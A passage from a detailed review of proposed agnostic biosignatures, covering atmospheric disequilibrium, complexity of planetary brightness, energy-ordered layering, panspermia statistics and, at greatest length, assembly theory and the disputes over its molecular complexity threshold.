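Photosynthesis later reversed the trend by using sunlight to make oxygen. *Disequilibrium biosignatures over Earth history and implications for detecting exoplanet life* (Krissansen-Totton, Olson and Catling, 2018) estimated Φ for earlier periods from geological evidence and models. Its estimates are at most 234 joules per mole for the Archean (4.0 to 2.5 billion years ago) and between 9.5 and 884 for the Proterozoic (2.5 billion to 541 million years ago). The Proterozoic range is wide mainly because geologists disagree about how much oxygen there was. If the low end is right, Earth had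 less available energy per mole than Mars does now, even though it had been inhabited for over a billion years, so no threshold in Φ would separate living planets from dead ones.

The physicist Axel Kleidon pointed out that the energy lost through methane escaping into the air is only 0.3 percent of the power of photosynthesis, so atmospheric disequilibrium is a poor guide to how active a biosphere is. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues reply that a biosignature only has to reveal that life exists. That is a fair answer, but it means that Φ shouldn't be read as an amount of life. Other critics say that Earth's disequilibrium is merely a consequence of its oxygen. This is mostly true today, since the nitric acid reaction consumes oxygen. But the Archean atmosphere had almost no oxygen and was still out of balance, with methane, carbon dioxide and nitrogen above liquid water.

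Wogan and Catling recommend looking at which reaction supplies the energy. Hydrogen and carbon dioxide react fairly easily with a catalyst, so finding large amounts of both is evidence against life. Nitrogen and oxygen face an energy barrier that organisms apparently cannot overcome, so that imbalance can persist on a living planet. For worlds like the Archean Earth, Krissansen-Totton's team suggests looking for methane together with carbon dioxide, preferably without much carbon monoxide, which microbes would consume. They consider methane possibly biological above one part in a thousand, and probably biological above one part in a hundred.

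These rules are more reliable than Φ alone but less agnostic, because our idea of what organisms can easily eat comes from the enzymes that evolved on Earth. Lloyd describes this trade-off. The disputes over individual gases on Venus and the exoplanet K2-18b are also about what chemistry can do without life.

### Complexity in a planet's brightness

A test that ignores chemistry would avoid this problem. In *Assessing Planetary Complexity and Potential Agnostic Biosignatures using Epsilon Machines*, Bartlett, Li and colleagues (2022) propose measuring how complex a planet's changes in brightness are. Even a distant planet that appears only as a point in telescopes varies in brightness as clouds form and continents rotate in and out of view. They hypothesize that planets with the most complex variations are the most likely to have life.

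An epsilon machine is the smallest model that predicts a series of measurements, statistically, as well as its past allows. To build one, an algorithm sorts past sequences into groups that lead to the same expectations about what comes next. Each group becomes a state of the model, and the model moves between states with certain probabilities. If it spends a share pᵢ of its time in state i, its statistical complexity is

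C = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin needs only one state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one, so its complexity is zero. A light that alternates on and off needs two states, each occupied half the time, so its complexity is 1 bit. Complexity is high only when the model must distinguish many situations to predict well, which is why Bartlett's team preferred this measure to ones that give random noise the highest score. They also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures unpredictability, and looked at the two together.

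The data came from DSCOVR, a satellite that photographs the sunlit side of Earth. The researchers averaged each image into a single pixel, as a telescope would see a distant planet. This gave them a year of brightness measurements at ten wavelengths, about one every two hours. The algorithm needs a limited set of values, so they rounded each measurement to one of 40 levels. They then made simplified Earths by replacing parts of the images with typical spectra of cloud, ocean, desert or vegetation. The unaltered Earth scored highest, followed by cloudy planets, cloudless planets with several types of surface, and cloudless planets with only one.

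For comparison, they used Cassini spacecraft images of Jupiter, which is presumed lifeless. Three wavelengths were close enough to DSCOVR's to compare. The team trimmed and resampled the data so that each planet had 364 points over 107 of its own days. Averaged over the three wavelengths, Earth's complexity was about 50 percent higher than Jupiter's and its entropy about 43 percent higher. Earth also scored higher on a measure based on how well a Zip program could compress the data.

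None of this shows that life caused the difference. Clouds had the largest effect on the simplified Earths, and the vegetation in those images was only a fixed colour, without seasons or growth. Bartlett and colleagues concede that they may have distinguished a fast-rotating planet with banded clouds from a slower one with more irregular weather. Comparing the planets over the same number of local days does not remove this problem, because 107 Jupiter days last only 44 Earth days, so Earth's weather had more than twice as long to change. Cassini's images were also coarser, which might have lowered Jupiter's score.

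Bartlett's team argues that life shaped the clouds indirectly, through billions of years of influence on the atmosphere and climate. That is plausible, but testing it would require a realistic simulation of a sterile Earth, which they say does not yet exist. Even if the hypothesis holds in general, some living planets would score low, such as one that always keeps the same face to its star and may have nearly stationary clouds, or one whose only life is slow-growing microbes deep underground.

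The method has a practical advantage over other measures of complexity. Likavčan notes that it is clear which observations an epsilon machine needs, whereas nobody has yet worked out how to use assembly theory in a remote search. Bartlett's team estimates that several local months of data might be enough, with a signal about ten times the noise. The score seems most useful for choosing planets to examine further.

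### Layers in order of energy

Life might also leave a pattern in where chemicals lie. In *Energy-ordered resource stratification as an agnostic signature of life*, Goyal and Tikhonov (2024) start by observing that organisms rarely live alone. They evolve into different species, which compete. Goyal and Tikhonov expect that if food enters a habitat from one side, such as the top of a microbial mat, organisms will use up the most energy-rich food nearest the source and poorer foods progressively deeper. Such layers are common on Earth, in microbial mats and in the sea.

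In the simplest version of their model, each species eats one resource. The growth rate of a species at a given depth is

s(YR − m) − Σ AⱼNⱼ,

where R is the amount of its food, Y the energy each unit provides, m the energy needed to stay alive, Nⱼ the abundance of competitor j and Aⱼ the harm that this competitor does. The factor s turns self-replication on or off. Species and resources also diffuse through the habitat. The species with the richest food grows fastest near the source and suppresses the others there. Their food goes uneaten and spreads deeper, where the species with the second-richest food wins, and so on.

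Goyal and Tikhonov ran 1,000 simulations under random conditions and correlated the energy of each resource with how deeply it penetrated. With both self-replication and competition, the resources almost always ended up in order of energy. Without self-replication, energy had no effect on how fast a resource disappeared. Without competition, species mixed freely and used up all the resources together. The ordering persisted when species could eat several foods, share a food or live on one another's waste.

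The crucial claim is that nonliving processes would not produce the same order. Sediments also form layers, but their order depends on properties such as solubility, which have no obvious connection with energy. Goyal and Tikhonov also argue that the speed of a nonliving reaction depends on its energy barrier, which is generally unrelated to the energy the reaction releases. This holds for reactions in general, but among similar reactions, those that release more energy often have lower barriers. Related compounds could therefore disappear in order of energy without life. The model cannot show this because its nonliving version gives every resource the same reaction speed. When there are few layers, the right order could also arise by chance. If all orders are equally likely, this happens once in 120 cases with five resources and once in six with three.

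The theory also assumes that organisms get more energy from compounds that contain more of it. This may take a long time to become true. Earth's organisms, for example, needed millions of years to evolve the ability to digest lignin, the tough material in wood. Goyal and Tikhonov think telescopes probably couldn't detect the layers, except perhaps in an atmosphere. Spacecraft could bring back samples, but current methods preserve little of their spatial structure. Ancient rocks on Earth may be a better place to begin.

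### Planets that resemble their neighbours

All these tests are applied to one planet at a time, so an unknown process there can produce a false result. Smith and Sinapayen (2024), in *An Agnostic Biosignature Based on Modeling Panspermia and Terraforming*, look for a pattern across many planets instead. If life can travel between stars (panspermia) and changes the planets it reaches (terraforming, intentional or not), planets near each other will become more alike than expected by chance, even if none has a recognizable biosignature. In *Statistical Signatures of Panspermia in Exoplanet Surveys* (2015), Lin and Loeb had started with planets already known to have life and used their positions to test whether life had spread between them.

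Smith and Sinapayen's simulation contains 1,000 planets at random positions, each around its own star. Each planet has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, which represent what astronomers could observe about it. One planet starts out alive. At regular intervals, each living planet sends life to the most similar lifeless planet within a set distance. When life arrives, the target planet keeps one of its ten numbers and takes the other nine from the planet that sent the life. It then starts sending out life too.

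The researchers detect the result with the Mantel test, which ecologists use on similar problems. For every pair of planets, they calculate the distance between them in space and the difference between their compositions, and measure how strongly the two are correlated. They repeatedly shuffle the compositions among the planets to see how often chance alone produces such a strong correlation. The correlation became significant at the 1 percent level once life had reached about 70 of the 1,000 planets. It peaked when life had reached about 75 percent of them and then fell, because by that stage nearly all the planets were alike.

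The test shows that some planets are probably alive but not which ones. To identify candidates, Smith and Sinapayen group planets by composition alone. They keep a group only if it is compact in space and if removing it does not strengthen the overall correlation. The first such group appeared when 40 planets were alive, and it contained 19.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Share of lifeless planets that the method correctly leaves out | Close to 100 percent throughout |
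| Sensitivity | Share of living planets that the method finds | From 100 percent down to almost zero, generally falling as life spreads |

The researchers accepted missing many living planets in exchange for few false alarms. But when living planets are rare, even a test with high specificity can produce a group of flagged planets that includes many lifeless ones. With 960 lifeless planets, a specificity of 99 percent would still allow about ten false alarms, about half of a group of 19 flagged planets.

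These rates also depend on the simulation's assumption that lifeless planets resemble their neighbours only by chance. Real lifeless planets might be alike for other reasons, because stars that form in the same cloud have similar compositions and stars closer to the centre of the galaxy tend to contain more heavy elements. Smith and Sinapayen acknowledge that such a resemblance would raise the threshold for a detection, and that if it were strong, the spread of life might even reduce the statistical significance. They describe their simulation as a best case. Matching it would also require comparable data on roughly a thousand planetary atmospheres, far more than astronomers have for small planets today.

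The method assumes nothing about the chemistry of life, but it does assume that life crosses interstellar space, alters planets visibly and makes each new planet resemble the last. As far as anyone knows, Earth's life has never done this, so the method would miss it, although Sagan's test detected it.

Life must also spread quickly, because stars drift apart. Smith and Sinapayen estimate that the Sun's neighbourhood rearranges itself within 0.6 to 5 million years. If the number of living planets doubles with each generation of journeys, reaching 40 planets takes about six generations, whose successive journeys total some 18 parsecs (59 light-years). At the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, this would take about a million years, which seems fast enough. But this leaves out the time needed for terraforming, and Earth's microbes took more than a billion years to oxygenate the air. Unless microbes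 elsewhere are far quicker, the pattern would have to come from a civilization that spreads life on purpose, which would make it a technosignature as well as a biosignature.

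## How assembly theory measures the history in a molecule

Assembly theory moves the search from whole planets to samples that fit in a laboratory instrument. The chemist Leroy Cronin of the University of Glasgow and Sara Walker of Arizona State University developed it with colleagues. Its central claim is that chance can make a complex object once, but many identical copies require a process that selects the object and makes it repeatedly.

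*The Physics of Causation* (Cronin and Walker, 2026) gives the example of Taxol, a cancer drug that occurs naturally in the bark of the Pacific yew. Each Taxol molecule has 113 atoms, and a gram of bark contains about 10¹⁶ identical copies. By one estimate, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible molecules of about that size or smaller, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Atoms joining at random would almost never form Taxol, let alone 10¹⁶ times in a gram of bark. The yew can make so many copies because it has inherited enzymes that assemble the atoms in the same arrangement every time.

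The theory turns this argument into two measurements. The copy number is the number of identical copies of an object in a sample. The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build the object from basic parts, given that any part already made can be reused without being rebuilt.

### Counting joins in a word

Take the word BANANA, with single letters as the basic parts:

1. N + A → NA
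2. NA + NA → NANA
3. B + A → BA
4. BA + NANA → BANANA

BANANA can't be built in fewer than four joins, so its assembly index is 4. PLANET also has six letters, but none repeat, so it takes five joins. BANANA takes one fewer because NA, once built, can be reused.

Repetition can save much more than that. Sixteen A's in a row take only four joins, since each join can double the length, whereas sixteen different letters take fifteen. Order matters too. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* (Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc. They have the same letters in the same numbers, and so the same Shannon entropy, but the first has an index of 4 because the pair zb can be reused, while the second has no reusable pair and an index of 5.

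Computer scientists often measure a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Kempes and colleagues count joins instead, and they explain why using an imaginary polymer whose units spell out the first 100 digits of the number e. A short program can print those digits. But there were no computers to direct chemistry before life began, so the polymer would have been about as hard to make as one with 100 random digits, and both have a high assembly index.

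### The same count for a molecule

The basic parts of a molecule are chemical bonds, each with an atom at either end, and two pieces join by sharing one or more atoms. Researchers usually leave out hydrogen because it complicates the calculation without improving how well the index distinguishes molecules.

Jirasek, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy*, give 5-aminoisophthalic acid an index of 7. This molecule is a ring of six carbon atoms. One carries a nitrogen atom, and two others each carry an acid group, which is a carbon bonded to two oxygens. Leaving out hydrogen, there are 13 bonds, so adding them one at a time would take 12 joins. If the ring's bonds alternate between double and single, the following path takes 7:

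1. Join a double carbon–carbon bond to a single one, which makes a chain of three carbons.
2. Add a single carbon–carbon bond at the double-bonded end.
3. Add a double carbon–oxygen bond to the new carbon.
4. Add a single carbon–oxygen bond to the same carbon. This completes an acid group, and the piece now has five bonds.
5. Join this piece to a second copy of itself.
6. Close the ring with another copy of the chain from step 1.
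7. Add the carbon–nitrogen bond.

Reusing a fragment with k bonds saves k − 1 joins, because one step adds the whole fragment. The five-bond piece saves four joins and the two-bond chain saves one, which reduces the total from 12 joins to 7.

Vimal, Parzych and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* that the intermediate pieces in these steps must respect the number of bonds each atom can form, but that nobody has to be able to make them. A factory or a cell may take a longer and quite different route. The index therefore measures the shortest history a molecule could have had, and the real one is usually unknown.

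### Why exact answers are hard to compute

A reader can check every path to BANANA by hand. For a molecule, Vimal's program finds all pairs of identical fragments that do not overlap, removes one fragment from a pair, and repeats the search on what is left. Each choice affects which fragments are available later, so the number of possible paths grows very quickly. Anthracene, a molecule of three fused carbon rings, has an assembly index of only 6, but it contains 406 such pairs, and the program needed 2,306 rounds of search. The problem is NP-hard, so the computing time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of bonds.

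Finding a short path is often easier than ruling out every shorter one, which the program must also do to establish the index with certainty. When Jirasek's team analysed the herbicide primisulfuron-methyl, their program found a path of 22 joins within 10 seconds but took about another 34 minutes to confirm that none was shorter.

Programs save time by abandoning a partial path once it can no longer beat the best one found. To check this, they assume that each remaining join doubles the size of the piece, which is the fastest growth possible. Vimal and colleagues used such shortcuts and faster code to reduce the time for a set of 55 natural products from an hour and a half to 13 seconds. But those molecules had at most 25 non-hydrogen atoms, and the search time grows exponentially again with larger ones. Researchers can stop the search early and use the length of the shortest path found so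 far, which may be higher than the true index.

### Why a single copy counts for nothing

A high index is not enough to show selection, because a long random string has one too. Copies make the difference, and Cronin and Walker illustrate why with a simple model. Suppose that at each join a piece can turn into any of b other structures, and that chance explores all of them evenly. Among N objects, the expected number of copies of one particular structure that takes d joins is

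N / (1 + b)^(d + 1).

Cronin and Walker set b at about 12 to match measurements of nonliving samples. In a sample of 10²⁰ molecules, a given structure that takes 10 joins should then occur about 56 million times, and a given structure that takes 20 joins should occur 0.0004 times on average. Some structures that complex would still turn up, because there are so many possibilities, but a second copy of any of them would be very unlikely. Real chemistry does not explore all possibilities evenly, and critics argue that ordinary biases could also favour particular products.

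Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combine the two measurements in what they call the assembly equation:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1) / N.

Here A is the "assembly" of the whole sample, aᵢ the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ its copy number, N the total number of objects and e the constant 2.718... The sum runs over all kinds of object. Dividing by N makes samples of different sizes comparable.

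The table shows how much one kind of object would add to A in a sample of 1,000 objects.

| Assembly index | Copies | Calculation | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 148 × 899 / 1,000 | 133 |
| 20 | 1 | 485 million × 0 / 1,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 485 million × 1 / 1,000 | 485,000 |
| 20 | 100 | 485 million × 99 / 1,000 | 48 million |

A single copy contributes nothing, however complex it is, because nᵢ − 1 is zero. A second copy of the complex object contributes over 3,000 times as much as 900 copies of the simple one. Sharma and colleagues chose an exponential because each join greatly increases the number of possible objects, which makes a particular one much harder to find. Once a process for making an object exists, further copies are easy to make, so A rises only in proportion to the copy number.

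The equation has since changed slightly. Cronin and Walker now use

A = (Ω / N) Σ nᵢ e^(aᵢ),

where the sum includes only objects with more than one copy and Ω is a constant. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, use the same sum without the constant. A single copy still counts for nothing, but now because the sum leaves it out. For two copies the result is twice the old one, and for 100 copies it is only 1 percent higher.

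A, the quantity the assembly equation calculates, is better understood as a score than as a probability. Each extra join makes a given structure 13 times rarer in Cronin and Walker's model of chance, but multiplies its weight in the equation by only 2.7.

Chemists rarely have to count copies to apply the theory. A laboratory mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, needs about 10,000 identical molecules to detect one kind. Any molecule it detects is therefore present in many copies, so in practice the test depends mainly on the assembly index.

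### What the theory means by selection

In biology, selection usually means that some organisms leave more offspring than others because of inherited differences. Assembly theorists use the word much more broadly. Cronin and Walker use it to mean reducing a set of options to those that persist. Kempes and colleagues apply it to any circumstances that produce some objects rather than others, from simple differences in reaction rates to modern genetics.

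Sharma and colleagues express this with an exponent, written here as s. If Nₐ is the number of different objects with assembly index a, new objects one step more complex appear at the rate

dNₐ₊₁/dt = k (Nₐ)^s,

where k sets the speed of discovery. When s = 1, everything made so far is available for further building and there is no selection. When s is below 1, only some of it is. With 10,000 objects at one level, for example, an exponent of 0.5 cuts the rate from 10,000k to 100k.

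They also compared two ways of building chains from a single kind of unit. In the undirected version, a program repeatedly joined two chains picked at random from those it had already made. In the directed version, one of the two was always the newest chain. After up to 10,000 steps, the directed version had explored a smaller share of the possible intermediate chains but had reached higher assembly indices. No chain was fitter than any other, and the "selection" was just the rule for reusing the newest chain, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge they put in by hand. The simulation shows how a bias can lead to complex objects before all the simpler ones have been tried, but not how such a bias would arise in nature.

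A bias is not enough if new kinds of object appear too quickly. Without constraints, the formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde, ends in tar, a mixture of so many different molecules that there are too few of each to identify. The tar has little assembly, even though chemists may call it complex, because its complex molecules occur in so few copies. If objects are copied much faster than new kinds appear, the raw material goes into more and more copies of simple objects. Sharma and colleagues expect complex objects to accumulate only when the two rates are similar and there is selection.

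Kempes, Walker and colleagues (2024) write in the preprint of the paper on computational complexity that the theory "does not require a definition of life". They aim instead to measure something only life does, which is to make complex objects in abundance. Researchers can use the test without first deciding whether a virus is alive or whether life needs cells. A drug from a factory and Taxol from a yew both pass, because both depend on a long history of selection.

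This replaces a definition with the hypothesis that only life and its products make complex objects in large numbers. For molecules, its supporters currently take "complex" to mean an assembly index above about 15. Researchers can test the hypothesis as long as they can identify nonliving samples by some other means. Cronin and Walker come closer to a definition when they use a threshold in the index to mark where life begins. If anything above the threshold counted as a product of life by definition, no discovery could contradict the hypothesis.

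The theory also leaves out what objects are for. Kempes and colleagues argue that nobody can list every possible use of an object in advance, but the ways of building it are finite. Their example is DNA that copies itself to new places in a genome. Biologists can recognize the working versions by their many copies, while a version disabled by mutation stays as a single copy.

### Estimating the index without knowing the structure

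The calculations above start from a known structure, which scientists would not have for an unfamiliar molecule from another world. They can still estimate its index from the number of distinct peaks in its spectrum. Two identical fragments have the same mass, and two atoms in identical surroundings absorb at the same frequency, so each pair produces one peak instead of two. A molecule built from repeated parts therefore has fewer peaks than one of the same size with no repetition, and it also takes fewer joins to build.

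Cronin thought of the assembly index while considering how mass spectrometers break molecules apart. In tandem mass spectrometry, the instrument isolates molecules of one mass, breaks them up by collision and measures the masses of the fragments. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) showed how to determine a molecule's complexity from the number of fragment peaks, which rises with the assembly index.

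Jirasek's team developed a more detailed method, which breaks the fragments again and arranges all the pieces in a family tree. A molecule's mass gives a first estimate of its index, because heavier molecules generally need more joins. That estimate can be far off if the molecule contains heavy atoms or repeated parts. The tree reveals both, so an algorithm can use it to estimate the index of each fragment and combine the results.

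Infrared spectroscopy measures which frequencies make a molecule's bonds vibrate. Jirasek and colleagues counted peaks between 400 and 1,500 cm⁻¹, where many vibrations involve large parts of the molecule at once. For 99 real compounds, the best straight line was

index = 0.45 × (number of peaks) − 2.3,

and its correlation with the computed index was 0.75. For 10,000 simulated spectra, the correlation was 0.86 but the line was quite different, with a slope of 0.21. A spectrum with 40 peaks would have an index of about 16 by the first formula and 8 by the second. The real spectra had gone through a filter that discarded weak peaks, which probably explains much of the gap. The peak count is therefore useful only with a formula calibrated for the same way of counting.

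Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) uses a magnetic field to distinguish carbon atoms by their surroundings. Carbons with fewer hydrogens attached have more bonds to other atoms and tend to add more to the index, so the formula gives them more weight:

index = 1.3C + 0.8CH + 0.6CH₂ + 0.3CH₃ + 2.1.

Each symbol in the formula stands for the number of distinct peaks from carbons with zero, one, two or three hydrogens. 5-Aminoisophthalic acid has eight carbons, but because the molecule is symmetrical they should produce only five peaks, three from carbons without hydrogen and two from carbons with one. The formula gives 3.9 + 1.6 + 2.1 = 7.6, close to the true value of 7. Across 101 real compounds, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the computed index. Combining different kinds of spectra improved the estimates further.

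Cronin and Walker consider the agreement between three such different instruments the strongest evidence that the index is a real property of molecules, comparable to electric charge. The agreement does show that the index is related to features all three can detect. But Jirasek's team fitted the infrared and NMR formulas to indices computed from known structures, so some agreement was to be expected.

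Instruments on spacecraft may not be able to break fragments repeatedly. The ones proposed for Titan and Europa would break molecules as they ionize them, often leaving no intact molecule to weigh. Rutter and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on the spectra of about 32,000 known compounds to predict the index from a single round of fragmentation. Its accuracy depended on keeping settings such as the ionization energy the same. The index assumes no particular biochemistry, but the model may be less accurate for molecules unlike those it was trained on.

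## Whether a high assembly index shows life

The threshold of about 15 comes from experiments published by Marshall and colleagues in 2021. They estimated the assembly indices of molecules from living things, from lifeless materials and from a few samples whose origin they did not know during the analysis. Only samples from living things produced values above about 15. Most later debate about the index concerns what this result means.

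### The samples behind the threshold

The team first computed assembly indices for 2.5 million known compounds. Below about 250 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom), a molecule's index depended closely on its mass. Among heavier molecules, the index varied much more between molecules of equal mass, so the team concentrated its tests on molecules of 300 to 500 daltons.

| Group | Samples |
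|---|---|
| Biological | *E. coli*, yeast, urinary peptides, seawater, Taxol, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky |
| Made in the laboratory without enzymes | Dipeptides, Miller–Urey mixtures (from sparks in simple gases), formose mixtures with and without minerals |
| Inorganic | Extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite |
| Dead | Coal, yeast burned at 200 and 400 °C |
| Blinded | Murchison meteorite, bay sediment, biological material about 30,000 and 14 million years old |

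The chemists extracted each sample with water and methanol and analyzed the extract in a tandem mass spectrometer. The instrument selected the 15 strongest signals from each extract and broke up the molecules that produced them. The chemists estimated the assembly index for each signal from the number of fragment peaks, because the two had a correlation of 0.89 in more than 100 known compounds. They used the highest estimate as the value for the whole sample.

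The method recognized biological molecules even in the 14-million-year-old material. It missed the bay sediment and some of the whisky, although living things had made or altered both. Marshall's team accepts such misses, since organisms make plenty of simple molecules too, and concludes that a low index says nothing against life. (The paper's discussion claims that the method avoids false negatives. This contradicts the results, and the authors may have meant false positives.)

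The values for mixtures are estimated from peak counts and could be too high, because different molecules can have the same mass. If the instrument breaks up two such kinds together, it records the fragments of both. The team took steps against this and does not believe it affected the results.

### From the laboratory to a spacecraft

The 2021 instrument had much higher resolution than those expected on planned missions. According to *Science Objectives for Flagship-Class Mission Concepts*, a plan for exploring Saturn's moon Enceladus, a spacecraft could determine the assembly index from particles in the moon's plume. It would need a spectrometer that can isolate single kinds of molecule with masses from 250 to at least 800 daltons and detect them at concentrations of about one part per billion.

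The machine-learning model that Rutter and colleagues published in August 2026 is meant for simpler instruments, which break molecules only once. Its average squared relative error was 0.04 on compounds outside its training data, compared with 0.12 for the best simple formula. The error was 0.07 on a second collection of spectra, from other instruments. An error of 0.04 means that predictions were typically off by about 20 percent. If that holds across the scale, the estimate for a molecule with an index of 15 would typically be off by three joins.

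In simulated spectra, a model trained at a collision energy of 40 electronvolts had a prediction error of 0.031 at that energy and 0.060 at 10 electronvolts. Rutter's team therefore wants instrument settings standardized. But this test changed the energy fourfold, and a small drift in a well-kept instrument might increase the error less.

The model also tends to rate complex molecules too low and simple ones too high. Rutter and colleagues regard this as a safeguard against false alarms. It mostly is, but the model may overrate heavy molecules with long hydrocarbon chains because they break into so many pieces. A mission could realistically find such chains. The largest organic molecule yet discovered on Mars is dodecane, a chain of 12 carbons that takes only five joins to build. A mission would also have to separate a mixture into individual compounds before measuring them, which the 2021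 method did not require.

### Atmospheres

Some researchers want to apply assembly theory to planets that no spacecraft will reach. *Searching for Life-As-We-Don't-Know-It* (2026), a white paper from March, argues that planning for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a future space telescope, has focused too much on Earth-like planets. It proposes simulating what the telescope would see with different instruments and levels of noise, and calculating the assembly of each simulated atmosphere. One aim is to find out whether astronomers could read the assembly from a spectrum without first identifying the gases.

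*Early Exploration of the Scientific Discovery Space for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) outlines a programme for the telescope to take spectra of about 30 planets less than twice as wide as Earth. Astronomers would favour older planetary systems, where life would have had more time to change a whole planet, and would ideally know the systems' ages to within 2 billion years.

The threshold of 15 would be no use in such a survey. Carbon dioxide takes one join, as does dimethyl sulfide, a gas that some astronomers have suggested as a biosignature. Methane has only bonds to hydrogen, which the count leaves out. The calculation would have to treat the gases as a set, for instance by finding the shortest path that builds them all using shared parts, and it would need a new threshold based on lifeless atmospheres.

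Under the observing plan, astronomers would only need to detect the gases, not measure their amounts. This makes the observations easier but loses useful evidence. Methane in Earth's air points to life because there is far more of it than chemical equilibrium allows, and a list of gases without their amounts would not show this excess.

### Is the index a form of data compression?

ZIP programs find repeated passages in a file and store each one only once. The assembly index also counts a repeated part only once, and a group that includes the computer scientist Hector Zenil of King's College London argues that the index is essentially a compression measure. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2022), in *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory*, compared the index with several older measures on 99 molecules from the 2021 experiments. Its correlation with Lempel–Ziv–Welch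 (LZW), a standard compression method, was 0.87. They report that compression separated organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index did.

Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues (2024) say in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy* that they have proved the index belongs to the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods, whose results approach Shannon entropy as the data grow longer. They also say that the published separation of compounds comes entirely from molecular length, which the assembly theorists did not control for.

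Kempes and colleagues reply with counterexamples. Their strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc have the same entropy but different assembly indices, and Huffman coding, another standard compression method, gives them codes of equal length. The index also grows differently from the number of LZW steps. For a single repeated letter, n LZW steps can cover a string of length n(n + 1)/2, whereas k joins can build one of length 2ᵏ. A run of 1,024 A's therefore takes 10 joins but about 45 LZW steps.

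They also argue more generally that, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, no ordinary compression program can always give the same answer as the index. Ordinary compression is fast, but computing the exact index is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Much of this dispute is over the word "equivalent". Kempes and colleagues have shown that the exact index differs from the output of the usual programs. Ozelim's team uses the word to refer to membership in a family and behaviour in very long strings, so a single short counterexample does not persuade them. Neither argument settles much about molecules with 20 or 40 bonds, which are not strings and are too small for a result about very long strings to apply. Kempes and colleagues also concede that the index may be equivalent to some optimal form of compression that is just as hard to compute. Measuring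 complexity by counting reused parts is therefore an old idea, although this particular count may be new. Assembly theorists have added the connection to copy number and to measurements that a chemist can make without knowing a molecule's structure.

Whether a measure can detect life does not depend on whether it is original. Mathis, a co-author of the 2021 paper, answered the practical criticism in *On the Salient Misunderstandings of Assembly Theory* (2022). He pointed out that the critics had compared compounds labelled "natural product", "metabolite", "pharmaceutical" and "industrial compound". All four come from organisms or from technology, so sorting them is not a test for life. The relevant comparison was between mixtures such as yeast and the Murchison meteorite.

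The critics' paper makes such a comparison on 18 extracts with published spectra. The correlation between the index and run-length encoding, which replaces a run of identical symbols with a count, was 0.9. But the critics gave the compression programs a table of the peaks in each spectrum, and Marshall's team had estimated the index from the number of peaks. More peaks will usually raise both figures, so one would expect a high correlation even if the index of a known molecule is not the same thing as its compressed length. The result does suggest that the 2021 test sorted the samples by a count of fragments, and that other ways of summarizing the peaks might have sorted them equally well.

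The objection about size is harder to dismiss. Rutter and colleagues found that, in three large databases, the number of bonds in a molecule accounts for between 64 and 74 percent of the variation in the index (on logarithmic scales). The 2021 test of mixtures limited this effect by including only molecules between 300 and 500 daltons, apart from Taxol. Ozelim's team is therefore wrong if it means that nobody controlled for size at all. But the test only partly controlled for size, because a molecule at the top of that range can have many more bonds than one at the bottom.

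An obvious check is to compare molecules of equal size, as Rutter and colleagues did with natural products and PubChem, a general database of about 100 million chemicals. Among molecules with 20 bonds, the index distinguished the two collections better than two older measures of complexity did, but the natural products had the lower average. High complexity for a given size seems to be more typical of the drug industry than of organisms, and Rutter and colleagues suggest that the most extreme compounds in PubChem could serve as molecular technosignatures. The comparison does not test the index as a sign of life, because PubChem is not a collection of lifeless chemistry. A better test would compare molecules from organisms with molecules of the same size from meteorites and laboratory mixtures.

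The assembly index clearly improves on an older measure in at least one case. Benzo(j)fluoranthene, a compound of fused carbon rings found in meteorites, scores about 1,000 on a complexity scale devised by the chemist Steven Bertz. Molecules with that score have an average assembly index of about 15, which would make the compound look like a possible sign of life. Its actual index is 6, because its rings repeat the same few parts.

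Rutter and colleagues also claim that no cutoff on the older scales works as well as an assembly index of 15, because such cutoffs would have false-positive rates of 17 to 32 percent. They calculated these rates from a database that contains only natural products, and they counted a molecule as a false positive if it was complex by the older scale but not by the assembly index. The percentages therefore measure how often the scales disagree, not which of them is better at recognizing life. Kempes and colleagues likewise expect assembly to make fewer errors than purely algorithmic measures because it has a physical basis. Their argument is a reason to compare the measures' error rates, but it doesn't establish which measure makes fewer errors.

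### Minerals above the threshold

In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (2024), the mineralogist Robert Hazen, with Burns and other colleagues, looked for exceptions among rocks. They calculated assembly indices for several heteropolyanions, which are tightly bonded clusters of oxygen and other elements. Many minerals contain these clusters, some of which are thought to form in water and then pack together into crystals.

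| Mineral | Part counted | Index by the 2021 method | Exact index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcite | Carbonate group | 3 | 2 |
| Beryl | Ring of six silicate groups | 6 | 5 |
| Fluor-uvite, a tourmaline | Silicate ring with magnesium and borate | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | Arsenic–vanadium cluster | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | Uranium–copper–calcium carbonate cluster | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | Uranium carbonate cage | 20 | 18 |
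| Ilmajokite | Titanium silicate cluster | 21 | 18 |

The two columns differ mainly because the 2021 method counts forming an initial bond as a step, while the exact method starts with bonds already formed. Carbonate, with three carbon–oxygen bonds, takes three steps by the 2021 method and two by the exact method. The gap tends to grow in clusters that combine several kinds of bond. Hazen and colleagues estimate that a threshold of 15 by the 2021 method corresponds to 13 or 14 on the exact scale. Ewingite and ilmajokite exceed the threshold on both scales.

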